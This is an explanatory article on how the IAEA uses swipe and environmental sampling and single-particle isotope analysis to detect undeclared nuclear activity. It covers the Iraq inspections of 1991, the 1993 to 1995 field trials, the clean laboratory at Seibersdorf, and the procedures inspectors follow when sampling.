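# Environmental Sampling and Particle Analysis for Detecting Undeclared Nuclear Activity

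## Why nuclear work leaves traces

Environmental sampling means analysing dust, soil, water or plants from a place to find out what nuclear work people have done there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-related body that inspects states' nuclear activities, uses it mainly to look for work that a government has not reported. Inspectors wipe a surface with a cotton cloth 10 cm square, called a swipe, and laboratories search the dust on it for uranium and plutonium. Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* (2022) explains that one wipe picks up millions of particles. The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* reports that by 2021 inspectors had collected about 15,000 samples at more than 450 locations in 84 countries.

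### What states promise

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state except the five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are the IAEA's inspections, measurements and records checks. The IAEA's model for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, applies safeguards to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The state must declare its material and plants, keep accounts and let inspectors check them. These accounts can reveal a theft from a declared store, but they cannot reveal a plant that was left out of them. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology, notes that a state could build a secret enrichment plant next to a declared one and share its staff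 and power supply. The declared plant's books would still balance as long as no material passed between the two. According to the IAEA, its inspectors concentrated on declared material until the 1990s, when Iraq's secret weapons programme and events in North Korea led to a change. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) now lists detecting undeclared material and activities anywhere in a state among the agency's objectives. Undeclared activity means nuclear or related work that a state had to report and did not. In 2024, 182 of the 190 states under safeguards had comprehensive agreements of this kind, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Of those, 137 also had an additional protocol in force, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

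### Isotopes and the two routes to a bomb

Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234, usually 52 to 54 atoms in a million. The share of uranium-234 varies a little from ore to ore. The other two shares hardly vary, except at a deposit in Gabon where a slow natural chain reaction used up some of the uranium-235 more than a billion years ago.

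Of the three natural isotopes of uranium, only uranium-235 can support a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits frees enough neutrons to split others. Enrichment means both the share of uranium-235 in the material and the process that raises it. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%. The IAEA sets the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20%. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the same figure as the minimum for any nuclear explosion, though an effective weapon needs much higher enrichment. The process leaves behind depleted uranium, which typically contains about 0.3% uranium-235 at commercial plants.

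The two isotopes are chemically identical and differ in weight by about one per cent, so a plant can separate them only a little at a time. Operators first convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a solid that turns to gas at about 57 °C. In a centrifuge plant, the gas passes through a cascade, a series of spinning machines in which each stage sends a slightly richer stream forward and a slightly poorer one back. Low-enriched uranium takes fewer than 20 centrifuge stages and highly enriched uranium about 60. The older diffusion method needs roughly 1,000 stages for low-enriched uranium and 3,000 for highly enriched uranium.

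The other route is plutonium, which occurs in nature only in trace amounts. When a uranium-238 nucleus in reactor fuel absorbs a neutron, two radioactive decays turn it into plutonium-239. Some of the plutonium-239 then absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 grows the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Bomb-makers want little plutonium-240, so they take the fuel out early. A reactor with a heat output of about 30 megawatts can make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. To extract the plutonium, operators must reprocess the fuel. They chop it up, dissolve it in acid, and use solvents to separate the plutonium from the uranium and from the fission products, the radioactive fragments of split nuclei.

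### What each step sheds

| Step | What the operators do | Typical traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | Turn ore into concentrate ("yellowcake", mostly U3O8) | Concentrate dust with natural isotopic proportions |
| Conversion | Turn concentrate into uranium hexafluoride | Uranium oxides and uranyl fluoride, still with natural proportions |
| Enrichment | Raise the share of uranium-235 | Uranyl fluoride, from depleted up to the highest enrichment reached |
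| Fuel or metal making | Turn uranium into oxide fuel or metal | Uranium oxide and metal dust |
| Reactor operation | Irradiate uranium | Tritium and gases such as argon and krypton; few particles |
| Reprocessing | Dissolve fuel and extract plutonium | Krypton, iodine, technetium, caesium and other fission products; uranium and plutonium |
| Weapon-part making | Cast and machine metal | Particles of plutonium or highly enriched uranium |

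Uranium occurs naturally in soil and rock, so a dust sample with the natural isotopic ratio is not evidence of nuclear work unless the uranium's chemical form indicates processing. A grain of yellowcake, for example, has the same isotopic ratio as the uranium in the soil around it, but its chemical composition shows that it came from a mill. Uranium that people have chemically processed, whether or not they enriched it, is called anthropogenic uranium. Finding it unenriched is weaker evidence than finding enriched uranium, because it does not establish what the processing was for.

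Enrichment plants leave a more specific trace. Escaped hexafluoride reacts at once with moisture in the air:

UF6 + 2 H2O → UO2F2 + 4 HF

The solid product is uranyl fluoride, which laboratories also call uranium oxyfluoride. Kips, Kristo and Hutcheon (2009) report in *Study of Chemical Changes in Uranium Oxyfluoride Particles* that these particles range from several micrometres down to a few tens of nanometres. Each machine in a cascade holds gas at its own enrichment, so leaks from different points produce particles of different enrichments, and the most enriched particle sets a lower bound on the highest enrichment the plant has reached. If a plant declares only low-enriched production, the Office of Technology Assessment therefore considers highly enriched particles strong evidence that the plant once operated differently, provided the particles came from there. The Pacific Northwest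 National Laboratory in the United States (PNNL, 2016) also found that ions of uranium bound to fluorine strongly suggest that a particle came from enrichment work, whatever its isotopic composition.

The rare isotopes of uranium give evidence of a material's history. Uranium-236 forms when a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron without splitting, so its presence at an enrichment plant means that the plant has handled uranium from a reactor, and it is likely that somebody reprocessed spent fuel. The isotope can linger in the equipment for years and contaminate later batches of natural uranium. Uranium-234 can help identify the enrichment method, because centrifuges and diffusion plants enrich it together with uranium-235, while electromagnetic and laser processes can separate the two. Uranium-232 also forms in reactors. Zsigrai, Nguyen and Berlizov (2015), in *Gamma-spectrometric determination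 of 232U in uranium-bearing materials*, used its ratio to uranium-235 to distinguish material made of reprocessed uranium from material that was only contaminated by it.

In plutonium production, the reactor usually releases less than the reprocessing plant. Reactor fuel is sealed in tubes, which in most power reactors sit inside a pressure vessel, and little escapes apart from tritium and noble gases. At the reprocessing plant, operators chop and dissolve the fuel, which releases all the gas in it, and some of that gas is hard to trap. *Environmental sampling and analysis as a safeguards tool* (Perkins, Holdren and Wogman, 1994) describes noble gas emissions from both the reactors and the separation plants at Hanford, the American plutonium production site. Using 1991 emissions from the British reprocessing site at Sellafield, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a small plant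 with emission controls, making 8 kg of plutonium a year, would annually release about 125 g of iodine-129 and 15 g of technetium-99 into water, and some milligrams of carbon-14 and strontium-90. Operators can weaken part of this evidence by storing the fuel before reprocessing it. Iodine-131 has a half-life (the time in which half the atoms decay) of eight days, so long enough storage removes it, but caesium-137, with a half-life of 30 years, will outlast any plausible delay.

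### Why no plant is perfectly tight

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre analyses swipes for the IAEA at its laboratory in Karlsruhe. Its *Environmental sample analysis* states the principle behind environmental sampling, that every process, however leak-tight, emits small amounts of material. Fluids under pressure seep past the seals of pumps and valves. Moving solids creates fine particles, some of which pass through even the best ventilation filters. Larger amounts escape when people make mistakes or equipment fails.

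A state can considerably reduce these traces by filtering the air from process rooms, holding liquid waste inside the plant, and trapping gases on activated charcoal or by extreme cold. These measures carry their own risk, because a ruptured storage tank releases more at once than a small, steady leak. Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a small, well-built enrichment plant with high-efficiency filters, making enough material for one or two bombs a year, could be quite difficult to detect. It also noted that sampling would find nothing at a finished reprocessing plant that has never run. A working plant always sheds some material, but inspectors must get close enough to collect it, and a swipe taken inside the building is much more likely to pick it up than a leaf collected outside the fence.

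### Why cleaning does not change the ratio

Chemical reactions involve an atom's electrons, and isotopes of one element have the same number of electrons because they have the same number of protons. Any difference in how acid, detergent, fire or corrosion affects uranium-235 and uranium-238 is therefore too small to matter here. Cleaning a floor can remove most of the particles, but those left behind keep the same isotopic ratio.

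Kips and colleagues made uranyl fluoride particles by releasing uranium hexafluoride into humid air, then stored them under controlled conditions. In dry air, the ratio of fluorine to uranium had not fallen significantly after seven months. At 76 to 77% humidity, it fell to roughly between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier value, with wide differences between particles. A particle without fluorine may therefore still have come from an enrichment plant. Its isotopic ratio does not change.

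Only enrichment, irradiation in a reactor, radioactive decay and mixing alter that ratio. For uranium, the change from decay is negligible. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) lists a half-life of 700 million years for uranium-235, which means that only about five atoms in a hundred million decay in fifty years. Plutonium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years, is an exception. Mixing occurs when highly enriched uranium is dissolved together with natural uranium, giving a product with an intermediate ratio. The same thing happens when an analyst dissolves a whole swipe, which is one reason analysts also measure particles singly.

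### How much uranium one particle holds

A sphere of uranium dioxide 1 micrometre across, perhaps a fiftieth of the width of a hair, has a volume of πd³/6, or 0.52 cubic micrometres. The oxide has a density of about 11 grams per cubic centimetre, or 11 picograms per cubic micrometre, so the sphere weighs 5.7 picograms (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). Uranium makes up 88% of that, or 5 picograms. Dividing by the atomic weight, 238, and multiplying by Avogadro's number gives about 13 billion uranium atoms. A real grain may hold somewhat fewer because it can contain voids. Kips and colleagues saw small ones when they cut into one of their grains.

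The number of decays per year is the number of atoms times 0.693 divided by the half-life in years. For natural uranium, with the half-lives from Connick and colleagues, this comes to:

| Isotope | Atoms in the particle | Half-life (years) | Decays per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-238 | 12.7 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.0 |
| Uranium-235 | 92 million | 700 million | 0.09 |
| Uranium-234 | 680,000 | 250,000 | 1.9 |

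In total, the particle undergoes about four decays a year. Uranium-234 accounts for nearly half of them despite its tiny share of the uranium, because it decays much faster than the other isotopes. Enrichment increases that share. At 93% enrichment, Connick and colleagues attribute about 97% of the alpha radiation to uranium-234, and a particle of the same size would decay roughly once a day. Both rates are too low for finding a grain among millions of others. Researchers studying water from a damaged Fukushima reactor building searched for uranium particles with an electron microscope because uranium's long half-lives make its activity so low (*Analysis of particles containing alpha emitters in stagnant water*, 2024).

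Counting a particle's atoms is far more productive than measuring its radiation. An instrument that turns the particle into a stream of ions and registers only one atom in a hundred still records about 900,000 atoms of uranium-235. The random error of a count is roughly its square root, so this count is good to about 0.1%. Even the uranium-234 yields about 6,800 counts, with an error near 1%. A perfect radiation detector would record only about four events from the intact particle in a year, too few to determine much about its enrichment.

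The IAEA says it can detect less than one trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on a swipe. This sphere contains five trillionths of a gram of uranium. The agency's significant quantity, the amount at which it cannot rule out that a first nuclear explosive could be made, is 25 kg of uranium-235 when the uranium is highly enriched. A plant that processed that much and lost one part in a billion would lose 25 micrograms, enough for about five million particles of this size.

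## How sampling became routine, 1991 to 1996

### Bombed buildings in Iraq

The IAEA first used dust as evidence in Iraq. Under the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to let United Nations inspectors into every place where they suspected nuclear weapons work, and the Security Council assigned the nuclear inspections to the IAEA. Its first team arrived that May. By then Iraqi crews had removed and hidden much of the most incriminating equipment, and officials had prepared innocent explanations for the rest. With machines gone and buildings in ruins, the inspectors could not measure a plant's material and compare it with the records. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, they wiped items with cotton towels because they could not take conventional samples at a site destroyed by bombs. They also collected soil, plants and water outside the buildings.

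*Dans les coulisses*, by Donohue and Zeisler, describes how the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, handled the samples. Eight inspections in 1991 produced 464 samples of non-nuclear materials such as dust, soil and building materials, and 389 samples of nuclear material. The chemists put speed ahead of precision because early results helped later teams decide where to sample. They screened the samples for gamma rays and for X-ray fluorescence, the characteristic X-rays that each element gives off under irradiation. X-ray fluorescence could detect uranium down to about one microgram per square centimetre, the amount in some 200,000 particles a micrometre across. Ordinary soil contains about a microgram of uranium per gram, so faint results were hard to interpret. Government laboratories in several countries had more sensitive methods, and Donohue and Zeisler singled out the isotopic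 analysis of microscopic uranium particles as extremely useful.

The chemists also had a nearby reactor institute test some samples for fluorine and chlorine. Centrifuges use uranium hexafluoride, but calutrons, the electromagnetic machines that Iraq turned out to have built, use uranium tetrachloride.

### What the samples showed

Some of the uranium had isotopic ratios that matched nothing Iraq had declared, and outsiders knew of no enrichment plant in the country. The laboratories also found uranium with far less uranium-235 than the 0.3% that commercial plants leave in their waste, which suggested that Iraq had used calutrons. A calutron turns uranium into a beam of ions and bends the beam with a large magnet. The lighter uranium-235 ions follow a tighter curve and land in their own collector. Few of them reach the uranium-238 collector, so the uranium there is extremely depleted. The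 United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but soon replaced them because they were expensive and inefficient.

According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), only electromagnetic separation could have produced such uranium. The Office of Technology Assessment also considered laser separation possible but noted that nobody believed Iraq was ahead of Western laser developers. Experts still took a while to accept that anyone would choose a technique as old as electromagnetic separation.

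Iraq admitted the calutron programme in July 1991, during the third inspection. It is hard to say how much the samples contributed, because other evidence was also accumulating. An Iraqi engineer had defected and described the programme to American officials, and in late June inspectors filmed lorries carrying calutron equipment away from a site near Baghdad. The Office of Technology Assessment credited "sample analysis and other means".

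Dust may have provided an earlier clue. Iraq had held Western hostages near nuclear sites until December 1990, and in 1991 an unnamed American official told journalists that particles removed from the hostages gave evidence of calutron work. American analysts did not treat this as conclusive until they had more direct information. The story rests on that one anonymous account, and officials declined to say whether the particles included extremely depleted uranium.

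Once Iraq had admitted the programme, inspectors recovered calutron parts that Iraqi crews had broken up and buried. Chemists at Seibersdorf scraped graphite from the parts with a razor blade, washed the uranium out of the powder with nitric acid and measured its isotopes. Two pieces from the ion sources, where uranium entered the machine, held natural uranium, with 0.71% uranium-235. The uranium on nine pieces from the collectors ranged from 0.06% to 6.84% uranium-235. The results confirmed how the machines had worked, but the chemists already knew what equipment they were analysing.

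*Swipe Check* reports that the 1991 swipes contained the whole range of uranium, from depleted to highly enriched, but the enrichment figures that Donohue and Zeisler published for the calutron programme are all well below 20%, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched particles would not by themselves have proved secret enrichment, because Iraq also held declared research-reactor fuel enriched to 93% from France and 80% from the Soviet Union.

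Analysis could also weaken a suspicion. Inspectors had thought some pieces of steel were centrifuge parts, but laboratory tests showed that they were not maraging steel, the very strong alloy that centrifuge rotors need. Iraq did have a centrifuge programme, and inspectors found European centrifuge technology elsewhere. Davis and Kay (1992) judged in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the electromagnetic plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

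The work in Iraq also taught the IAEA how easily samples can give misleading results. A scientist from an American national laboratory apparently carried particles from his workplace to several Iraqi sites, where inspectors unknowingly collected them. Caesium from the Chernobyl accident turned up in samples, and one building's concrete contained 25 parts per million of uranium, close to the grade of a minable ore. The inspectors responded by tightening cleanliness and double-bagging each sample.

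IAEA staff told the Office of Technology Assessment that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have revealed the Iraqi programme, because Iraq had put prototype plants beside civilian ones that inspectors were already visiting. The Office added that Iraq might have built the prototypes elsewhere if it had expected sampling. But that would have cost more and might have exposed the plants to other kinds of surveillance.

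### Trials in eleven countries

The IAEA went on to use similar methods in South Africa and North Korea, but both cases, like Iraq, were exceptional. To find out whether sampling would work in ordinary inspections, the agency included it in Programme 93+2, a review of safeguards that began in 1993. Between September 1993 and March 1995 its inspectors ran 12 field trials in 11 countries that had agreed to cooperate: Argentina, Australia, Hungary, Indonesia, Japan (which hosted two), the Netherlands, South Africa, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some trials covered more than one site, such as the Swedish trial, which included three nuclear power stations, a research centre and a fuel factory.

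The inspectors wiped surfaces inside buildings and collected soil, leaves, water, sediment, and aquatic plants and animals outside them. At Pelindaba in South Africa, where a closed plant had produced highly enriched uranium for the country's nuclear weapons, the swipes held uranium particles ranging from depleted to highly enriched. Swipes from the process area, auxiliary rooms and outside the buildings gave comparable results. At Lucas Heights in Australia, a building still held traces of a small centrifuge project that the operators had dismantled 14 years earlier. Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant was a harder test because it had enriched uranium only to 1.2%, not far above the natural level, but the samples there also agreed with what the state had declared.

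The distance at which the traces could be found depended on the plant and on what the inspectors collected:

| Source | Sample | Farthest detection |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish reactors | Coastal water, sediment, plants and animals | Cobalt-60, up to 20 km |
| Dounreay reprocessing site, Scotland | Vegetation | Several signs of reprocessing, 30 km |
| Research centres | Vegetation and water | Several kilometres |
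| Reactors in general | Mainly water | Mostly on the site itself |

Iodine from Dounreay and Sellafield turned up in samples at Chalk River in Canada, where analysts used an accelerator mass spectrometer, an instrument that can detect one atom in a million billion. But Dounreay was a very large source, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a small hidden reprocessing plant probably could not be detected from so far away. A small hidden reactor would be harder still to detect. In the sea off Japan, the traces were so dilute that the results had limited value. Rivers worked better than oceans, and lichens and moss worked better than water for detecting traces of enrichment.

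A trial at a known plant can make a method look better than it is, because the analysts know what they should find. The unexpected results were more telling, since they revealed past work that the inspectors had not known about. The Australian building contained uranium with as little as 0.3% uranium-235, which was below what the operators had declared. When the IAEA asked why, it was told that the first tests had fed the centrifuge with uranium that was already depleted. At the Oak Ridge enrichment plant in Tennessee, the laboratories found plutonium, which an enrichment plant has no reason to handle. Years earlier the plant had re-enriched uranium recovered from Hanford reactor fuel, and that uranium contained traces of plutonium.

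Other surprises remained unexplained. In Hungary the inspectors found more caesium downstream of a reactor than upstream, which suggested leaking fuel. Caesium from the reactor should have come with cobalt-60, as it had in Sweden, but they found none. Uneven Chernobyl fallout or poor sampling could explain the higher caesium level downstream. At another site they found a single particle of 30% enriched uranium unrelated to any work there, which a previous visitor may have brought in.

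Much of this evidence came from the IAEA itself. The Office of Technology Assessment took its results largely from an article by two IAEA officials, Pellaud and Hooper, in *IAEA safeguards in the 1990s*, and from talks with agency staff. The detailed results could be published only with each host country's consent. The anomalies are harder to dismiss as promotion, because they include contamination and unanswered questions that reflected poorly on the agency.

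### Why swipes won

Soil, water and plants had all produced results, but swipes from inside buildings gave the clearest, especially when laboratories measured single particles. The IAEA Bulletin gives several reasons for concentrating on swipes. Inspectors can wipe surfaces right beside the equipment, where its traces are most concentrated. A swipe weighs far less than a kilogram of soil or a litre of water. Inspectors can take several at one spot so that different laboratories can check each other's results, and the IAEA can choose a cloth that contains very little uranium.

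Cost also favored swipe sampling over a dense network of air monitors to search for unknown plants. The safeguards budget had not grown in real terms for nine years, and the United States had paid for most of the laboratory work in the trials, spending a total of $6 million to $8 million over three years. The IAEA would have to pay such costs itself once sampling became routine. Inspectors could take swipes on visits they were already making, after a few days of training, while the air monitors would have cost far more.

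### What the Board accepted

The IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the agency, endorsed the general direction of Programme 93+2 at its meeting of 27 to 30 March 1995 and asked for specific proposals. Later that year it approved environmental sampling as a new safeguards measure, to begin in 1996. *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, by Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, summarises the trials' limited conclusion that samples from a site's immediate surroundings could increase assurance that no undeclared work was going on there.

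The IAEA held that its existing comprehensive safeguards agreements already allowed sampling at declared sites, so no state had to sign anything new. But inspectors could take samples only where they already had access, either on inspections or on visits to check a plant's design. They could therefore use sampling to find hidden activity inside a declared plant, but not to look for a hidden plant elsewhere. The authority to sample in other places came with the additional protocol, whose model text the IAEA's Board adopted in May 1997.

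### What states feared

Even governments with no undeclared nuclear activity had reasons to dislike sampling. A particle from an enrichment or fuel plant can show how the operator runs the process, and someone on the IAEA's multinational staff might pass that information to a company at home. States with nuclear weapons worried about revealing analytical methods they had developed for military purposes. Operators who had told the public that their plants released nothing risked embarrassment, because sampling could find plutonium at levels far too low to harm anyone but enough to alarm neighbours or complicate a licence.

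The most serious fear was of a false accusation. The particle of 30% enriched uranium in the trials showed how this could happen, because an inspector who found it at a plant that had declared only natural uranium would have had grounds for suspicion. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that confronting a state would require very strong evidence, with virtually no chance of error.

The IAEA addressed the commercial worry mainly by making the samples anonymous. According to Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue in *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, inspectors sent every sample under seal to Seibersdorf, where staff gave it a new number. The laboratories that analysed it did not know its country or plant. An analyst who knew that Argentina had made 1.2% uranium might still guess from the isotopes where such a sample came from. The protection was better for plants whose products resembled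 those of many others.

To avoid false accusations, the IAEA relied on clean handling and repeated checks. Inspectors used sealed kits and normally worked in pairs, one taking the sample and the other holding the bag, without swapping roles during the day. The agency mixed blank cloths and cloths with known amounts of material into the batches to detect when a laboratory reported uranium that was absent or missed uranium that was present. If a result did not fit a state's declaration, the agency could measure the sample again, take new ones and ask the operator for an explanation. It then discussed its evaluation of the plant with the state and could revise it if the state supplied relevant information. Asking had already proved useful in the Australian case, where the operators' records explained a result that isotopes alone could not.

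Fairness was also a concern, since a state might object if inspectors sampled its plants but not its neighbours'. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a list of perhaps 50 critical plants, which would be manageable and large enough to avoid charges of discrimination.

### The clean laboratory and the first baselines

These safeguards against error would have failed if the IAEA had contaminated the samples itself. Seibersdorf already handled grams of uranium and plutonium from ordinary inspections, and one stray grain could ruin a swipe. During the trials, samples had become contaminated several times at some outside laboratories. The agency therefore built a separate clean laboratory, which it commissioned in December 1995. Its cleanest area met the Class 100 standard, which allows at most 100 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic foot of air. The building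 cost about $3 million, half of it from the United States, and the instruments about $2 million more. Donohue, who later headed the laboratory, told Reuters that the laboratory was "an outgrowth of the first inspections in Iraq".

Sample collection began in January 1996 at enrichment plants and at installations with hot cells, which are heavily shielded rooms for handling very radioactive material by remote control. Hot cells mattered because a state could use one to separate plutonium from spent fuel.

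At each plant the inspectors first established a baseline, the set of traces against which they would compare later samples. They wiped the places most likely to hold residues of past and present work, and the IAEA checked the results against the plant's declared history. The trials had shown that the baseline had to come first, because without a record of the old centrifuge tests, an inspector at Lucas Heights might have mistaken 14-year-old residue for new work. However, if a baseline already includes highly enriched particles, new ones of the same composition will look like old residue.

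By June 1997 inspectors had taken baseline swipes at about 700 points in more than 45 enrichment plants and hot-cell complexes, and the IAEA had trained more than 90 people to collect them. Sampling during routine inspections began in 1998. By mid-2001 the number of plants and complexes sampled had reached 104.

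## Taking swipe samples at a site

Inspectors begin with a sampling plan specific to the plant, which sets out where they will wipe and how many samples they will bring back. The plan matters because a laboratory can measure only what the cloth picked up. *Incorporation of New, Automated Environmental Sampling Systems into Safeguards Approaches* (Boyer, Anheier and colleagues, 2013) describes the practice at centrifuge plants, drawing on the IAEA's 2005 sampling manual.

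Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors can take samples during ad hoc inspections of places where a state has reported nuclear material, during routine inspections at agreed points in declared plants, and during design visits. An additional protocol also lets them sample at fuel-cycle research sites and factories that handle no nuclear material. According to Kuhn and colleagues, a protocol lets the IAEA take samples wherever it considers them necessary, even at undeclared places, but searching a whole region would need separate approval from the Board. Inspectors first sampled under a protocol in April 1998. In 2024, 45 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force. Inspectors in those states generally have to keep to declared sites.

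### Where to wipe

The gas in a centrifuge plant is below atmospheric pressure, so a small crack mostly lets air in. Some uranium hexafluoride still escapes, and Boyer and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.1 kg a year for a large plant. That contains 68 g of uranium, enough for about 13 trillion particles of the size calculated earlier. Anheier, Munley and Alexander note in *Design of an Unattended Environmental Aerosol Sampling and Analysis System* that ventilation removes some of the escaped material and the rest spreads out before it settles, leaving only traces on any one surface.

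The best places are therefore close to where the gas escapes. The first five in this table come from the guidance that Boyer and colleagues describe:

| Place | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Flanges, service connections and sampling stations on the cascades | Workers open them, and gas escapes there | One connection may say little about other cascades |
| Surfaces around chemical traps | The traps hold uranium from the process | The uranium may be a mixture from many batches |
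| Connections for hexafluoride cylinders | Declared feed, product and waste all pass through | An operator could bring secret material in elsewhere |
| Service carts | They gather dust from many cascades | The dust does not show which cascade it came from |
| Benches, tools and dismantled equipment in maintenance areas | Parts arrive from the whole plant, including old ones | Old and new dust lie together |
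| Inside hot cells | Traces of work on spent fuel are strongest there | The swipes can be highly radioactive |

Inspectors can also sample the places that dust reaches from these points. *Implementation trial of high performance trace analysis/environmental sampling*, presented in 1997 by the European inspectorate Euratom and its laboratory in Karlsruhe, describes choosing sampling points partly by how particles escape and travel through a building. By that reasoning, an exhaust grille is a good place to swipe because air from a whole hall passes through it, and a waste store is another because it receives rags, filters and worn parts from rooms the inspectors may not enter that day.

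The age of the dust also matters. A ledge above head height, or the floor beneath a machine that nobody has moved for years, may hold particles from the plant's whole working life, so it is a better place to find out whether the plant ever made highly enriched uranium. A bench that staff wipe every week holds mostly recent dust, which is more useful for finding out what the plant is making now. If inspectors sample both and find an unusual composition only on the ledge, the particles probably came from past work, but the inspectors cannot be sure because they can't tell from a particle when it landed. The bench is worth swiping even after cleaning, since some particles stay behind.

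Besides being farther away, soil outside the building contains natural uranium that masks uranium from the process. A gram of soil usually contains about a microgram of natural uranium. If a five-picogram particle of 90% enriched uranium fell into it, the average enrichment would rise only from 0.7110% to 0.7114%, so an analyst would have to find the particle itself. Process uranium makes up much more of the total on an indoor surface. Soil is still useful where inspectors cannot enter a building or where nothing remains of it.

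### Many places or few

In a point sample, inspectors wipe one small area, such as the surroundings of a single glove box, several times with separate cloths. In a composite sample, they use one kit to wipe several places, such as the cylinder station, a cascade and the operator's scales. The IAEA took mostly point samples at first, but mainly composites by 2001. Kuhn and colleagues report that the change reduced the laboratories' work without making the samples less sensitive.

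Composite samples can give the same chance of detection as point samples at a lower cost. Suppose that one place in ten holds a revealing particle and that the laboratory finds every particle on a cloth. A point sample then has a 10% chance of success, a composite of five places has a 41% chance, and three such composites have a 79% chance. It would take 15 point samples to reach 79%. Each sample consists of at least four cloths, and an IAEA staff member put the cost at about $1,000 per cloth in 2013, including labour and laboratory time. If the laboratories analysed every cloth, the point samples would cost about $60,000 and the composites about $12,000.

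Inspectors cannot tell from a composite sample which of the five places held the particle. Boyer and colleagues also think point samples would probably be needed to detect unusual feed from its uranium-234 or uranium-236, because the plant's ordinary mixture of feed, product and waste can hide a small difference. A sensible plan is therefore to use composite samples on routine visits and point samples when something needs explaining.

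### The kit

Technicians pack the kits in the IAEA's clean laboratory, and inspectors open them only at the place they are about to sample. Each outer bag has a security seal and an expiry date, and inspectors must not use a kit if the seal is broken or the kit has expired. The standard kit that Kuhn and colleagues describe contains seven cotton cloths, each in its own small bag, along with larger bags, labels, two pairs of clean-room gloves, a pen, a control swipe and a form with instructions. By 2016 the IAEA gave the number of cloths as six to ten.

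The cotton must contain little uranium, survive rubbing against rough metal, and be easy for a laboratory to process. Cable-Dunlap, Trowbridge and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of active and passive environmental sampling for safeguards applications*, evaluated 40 natural and synthetic woven materials, some of them coated with solvents or with chemicals that bind uranium. They considered how much uranium each cloth already contained, how much it picked up, how easily it could be separated from the sample, and whether it added substances with the same mass as the isotopes under study. A sticky cloth might collect more dust and still be worse, because the laboratory has to remove the sticky substance.

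Sampling hot cells requires a tool that remote-controlled arms can handle. The IAEA's first tool was large and needed a lot of lead shielding for shipping. After advice from the operator of a hot-cell plant, the agency replaced it with small cellulose discs, which need less shielding and travel in plastic bottles through the plant's pneumatic tubes.

### Checking the inspectors first

Before sampling, the inspectors wipe their own clothing and keep the cloths for analysis. Boyer and colleagues give the example of an inspector who checks declared fuel plates enriched to 80 or 90% at a research reactor one day and visits a centrifuge plant the next. A few particles carried from the reactor on a sleeve could end up on the swipes and suggest that the centrifuge plant had made weapon-grade uranium. If the clothing swipe contains particles of the same composition, contamination from the clothing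 is a likely explanation.

A clean swipe of the inspectors' clothing also makes it less plausible for a state to blame them for a genuine finding. It cannot rule out contamination, because a quick wipe of a jacket may miss a particle, and particles can also travel on skin, papers and equipment.

### Wiping, bagging and labelling

The two inspectors divide the work strictly. The procedure treats the collector, who wipes the surfaces, as dirty. The assistant must stay clean and never touches a used cloth or the collector's gloves. Boyer and colleagues describe the sequence:

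1. Both put on gloves, and the assistant spreads half a square metre of clean aluminium foil on a flat surface.
2. The assistant takes out a fresh cloth and hands it to the collector, who wipes the chosen surface.
3. The assistant holds a small bag open, and the collector drops the cloth in.
4. The assistant closes the small bag and puts it into a larger one, which stays sealed until it reaches the laboratory.
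5. They repeat this for at least four cloths, all of which go to the IAEA.
6. The assistant returns the bags to the original kit bag and closes it, while the collector throws away all remaining supplies, including unused ones.

One person working alone would be faster, but could contaminate the next clean cloth after wiping a dusty flange. Inspectors double-bag each sample so that dust on the outside of the inner bag stays in the outer one. They throw away unused supplies because a leftover cloth may have picked up dust while the kit was open. The procedure takes 15 to 30 minutes, depending on the area, so each extra sampling point takes up a noticeable part of an inspection day.

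The IAEA prints an identification number on each kit in advance, and inspectors record on the form where they took the sample. That record is the only link between a cloth and a surface, since the laboratories do not know where the cloth came from. The kit also contains enough cloths to leave a set with the state if its authorities ask for one, so the state can have its own cloths analysed if it disputes a result. The two sets may differ because they come from neighbouring patches or repeated wipes of the same one. If a surface holds only three or four unusual particles, the IAEA's cloths may pick up all of them, so a clean result from the state's set does not refute the IAEA's finding.

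The inspectors check the closed bag for radioactivity and then carry it to Vienna or ship it under seal. Ordinary swipes are easy to transport because, as the Joint Research Centre notes, the radioactivity of the uranium particles is too low to detect. Laboratories then screen the swipes and analyze them in detail.

### Setting a baseline at an enrichment plant

For the baseline, inspectors swipe the cascade halls and all areas where people handle uranium, which may take more than one visit. Cooley and colleagues explain that analysts group the measurements into clusters of similar composition and use models of the fuel cycle to work out what the declared operations should have produced. Samples from a plant that makes 4% enriched uranium from natural feed should contain particles ranging from well below 0.7% to about 4%. A separate cluster at 30% would need an explanation before the baseline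 could be used for comparison.

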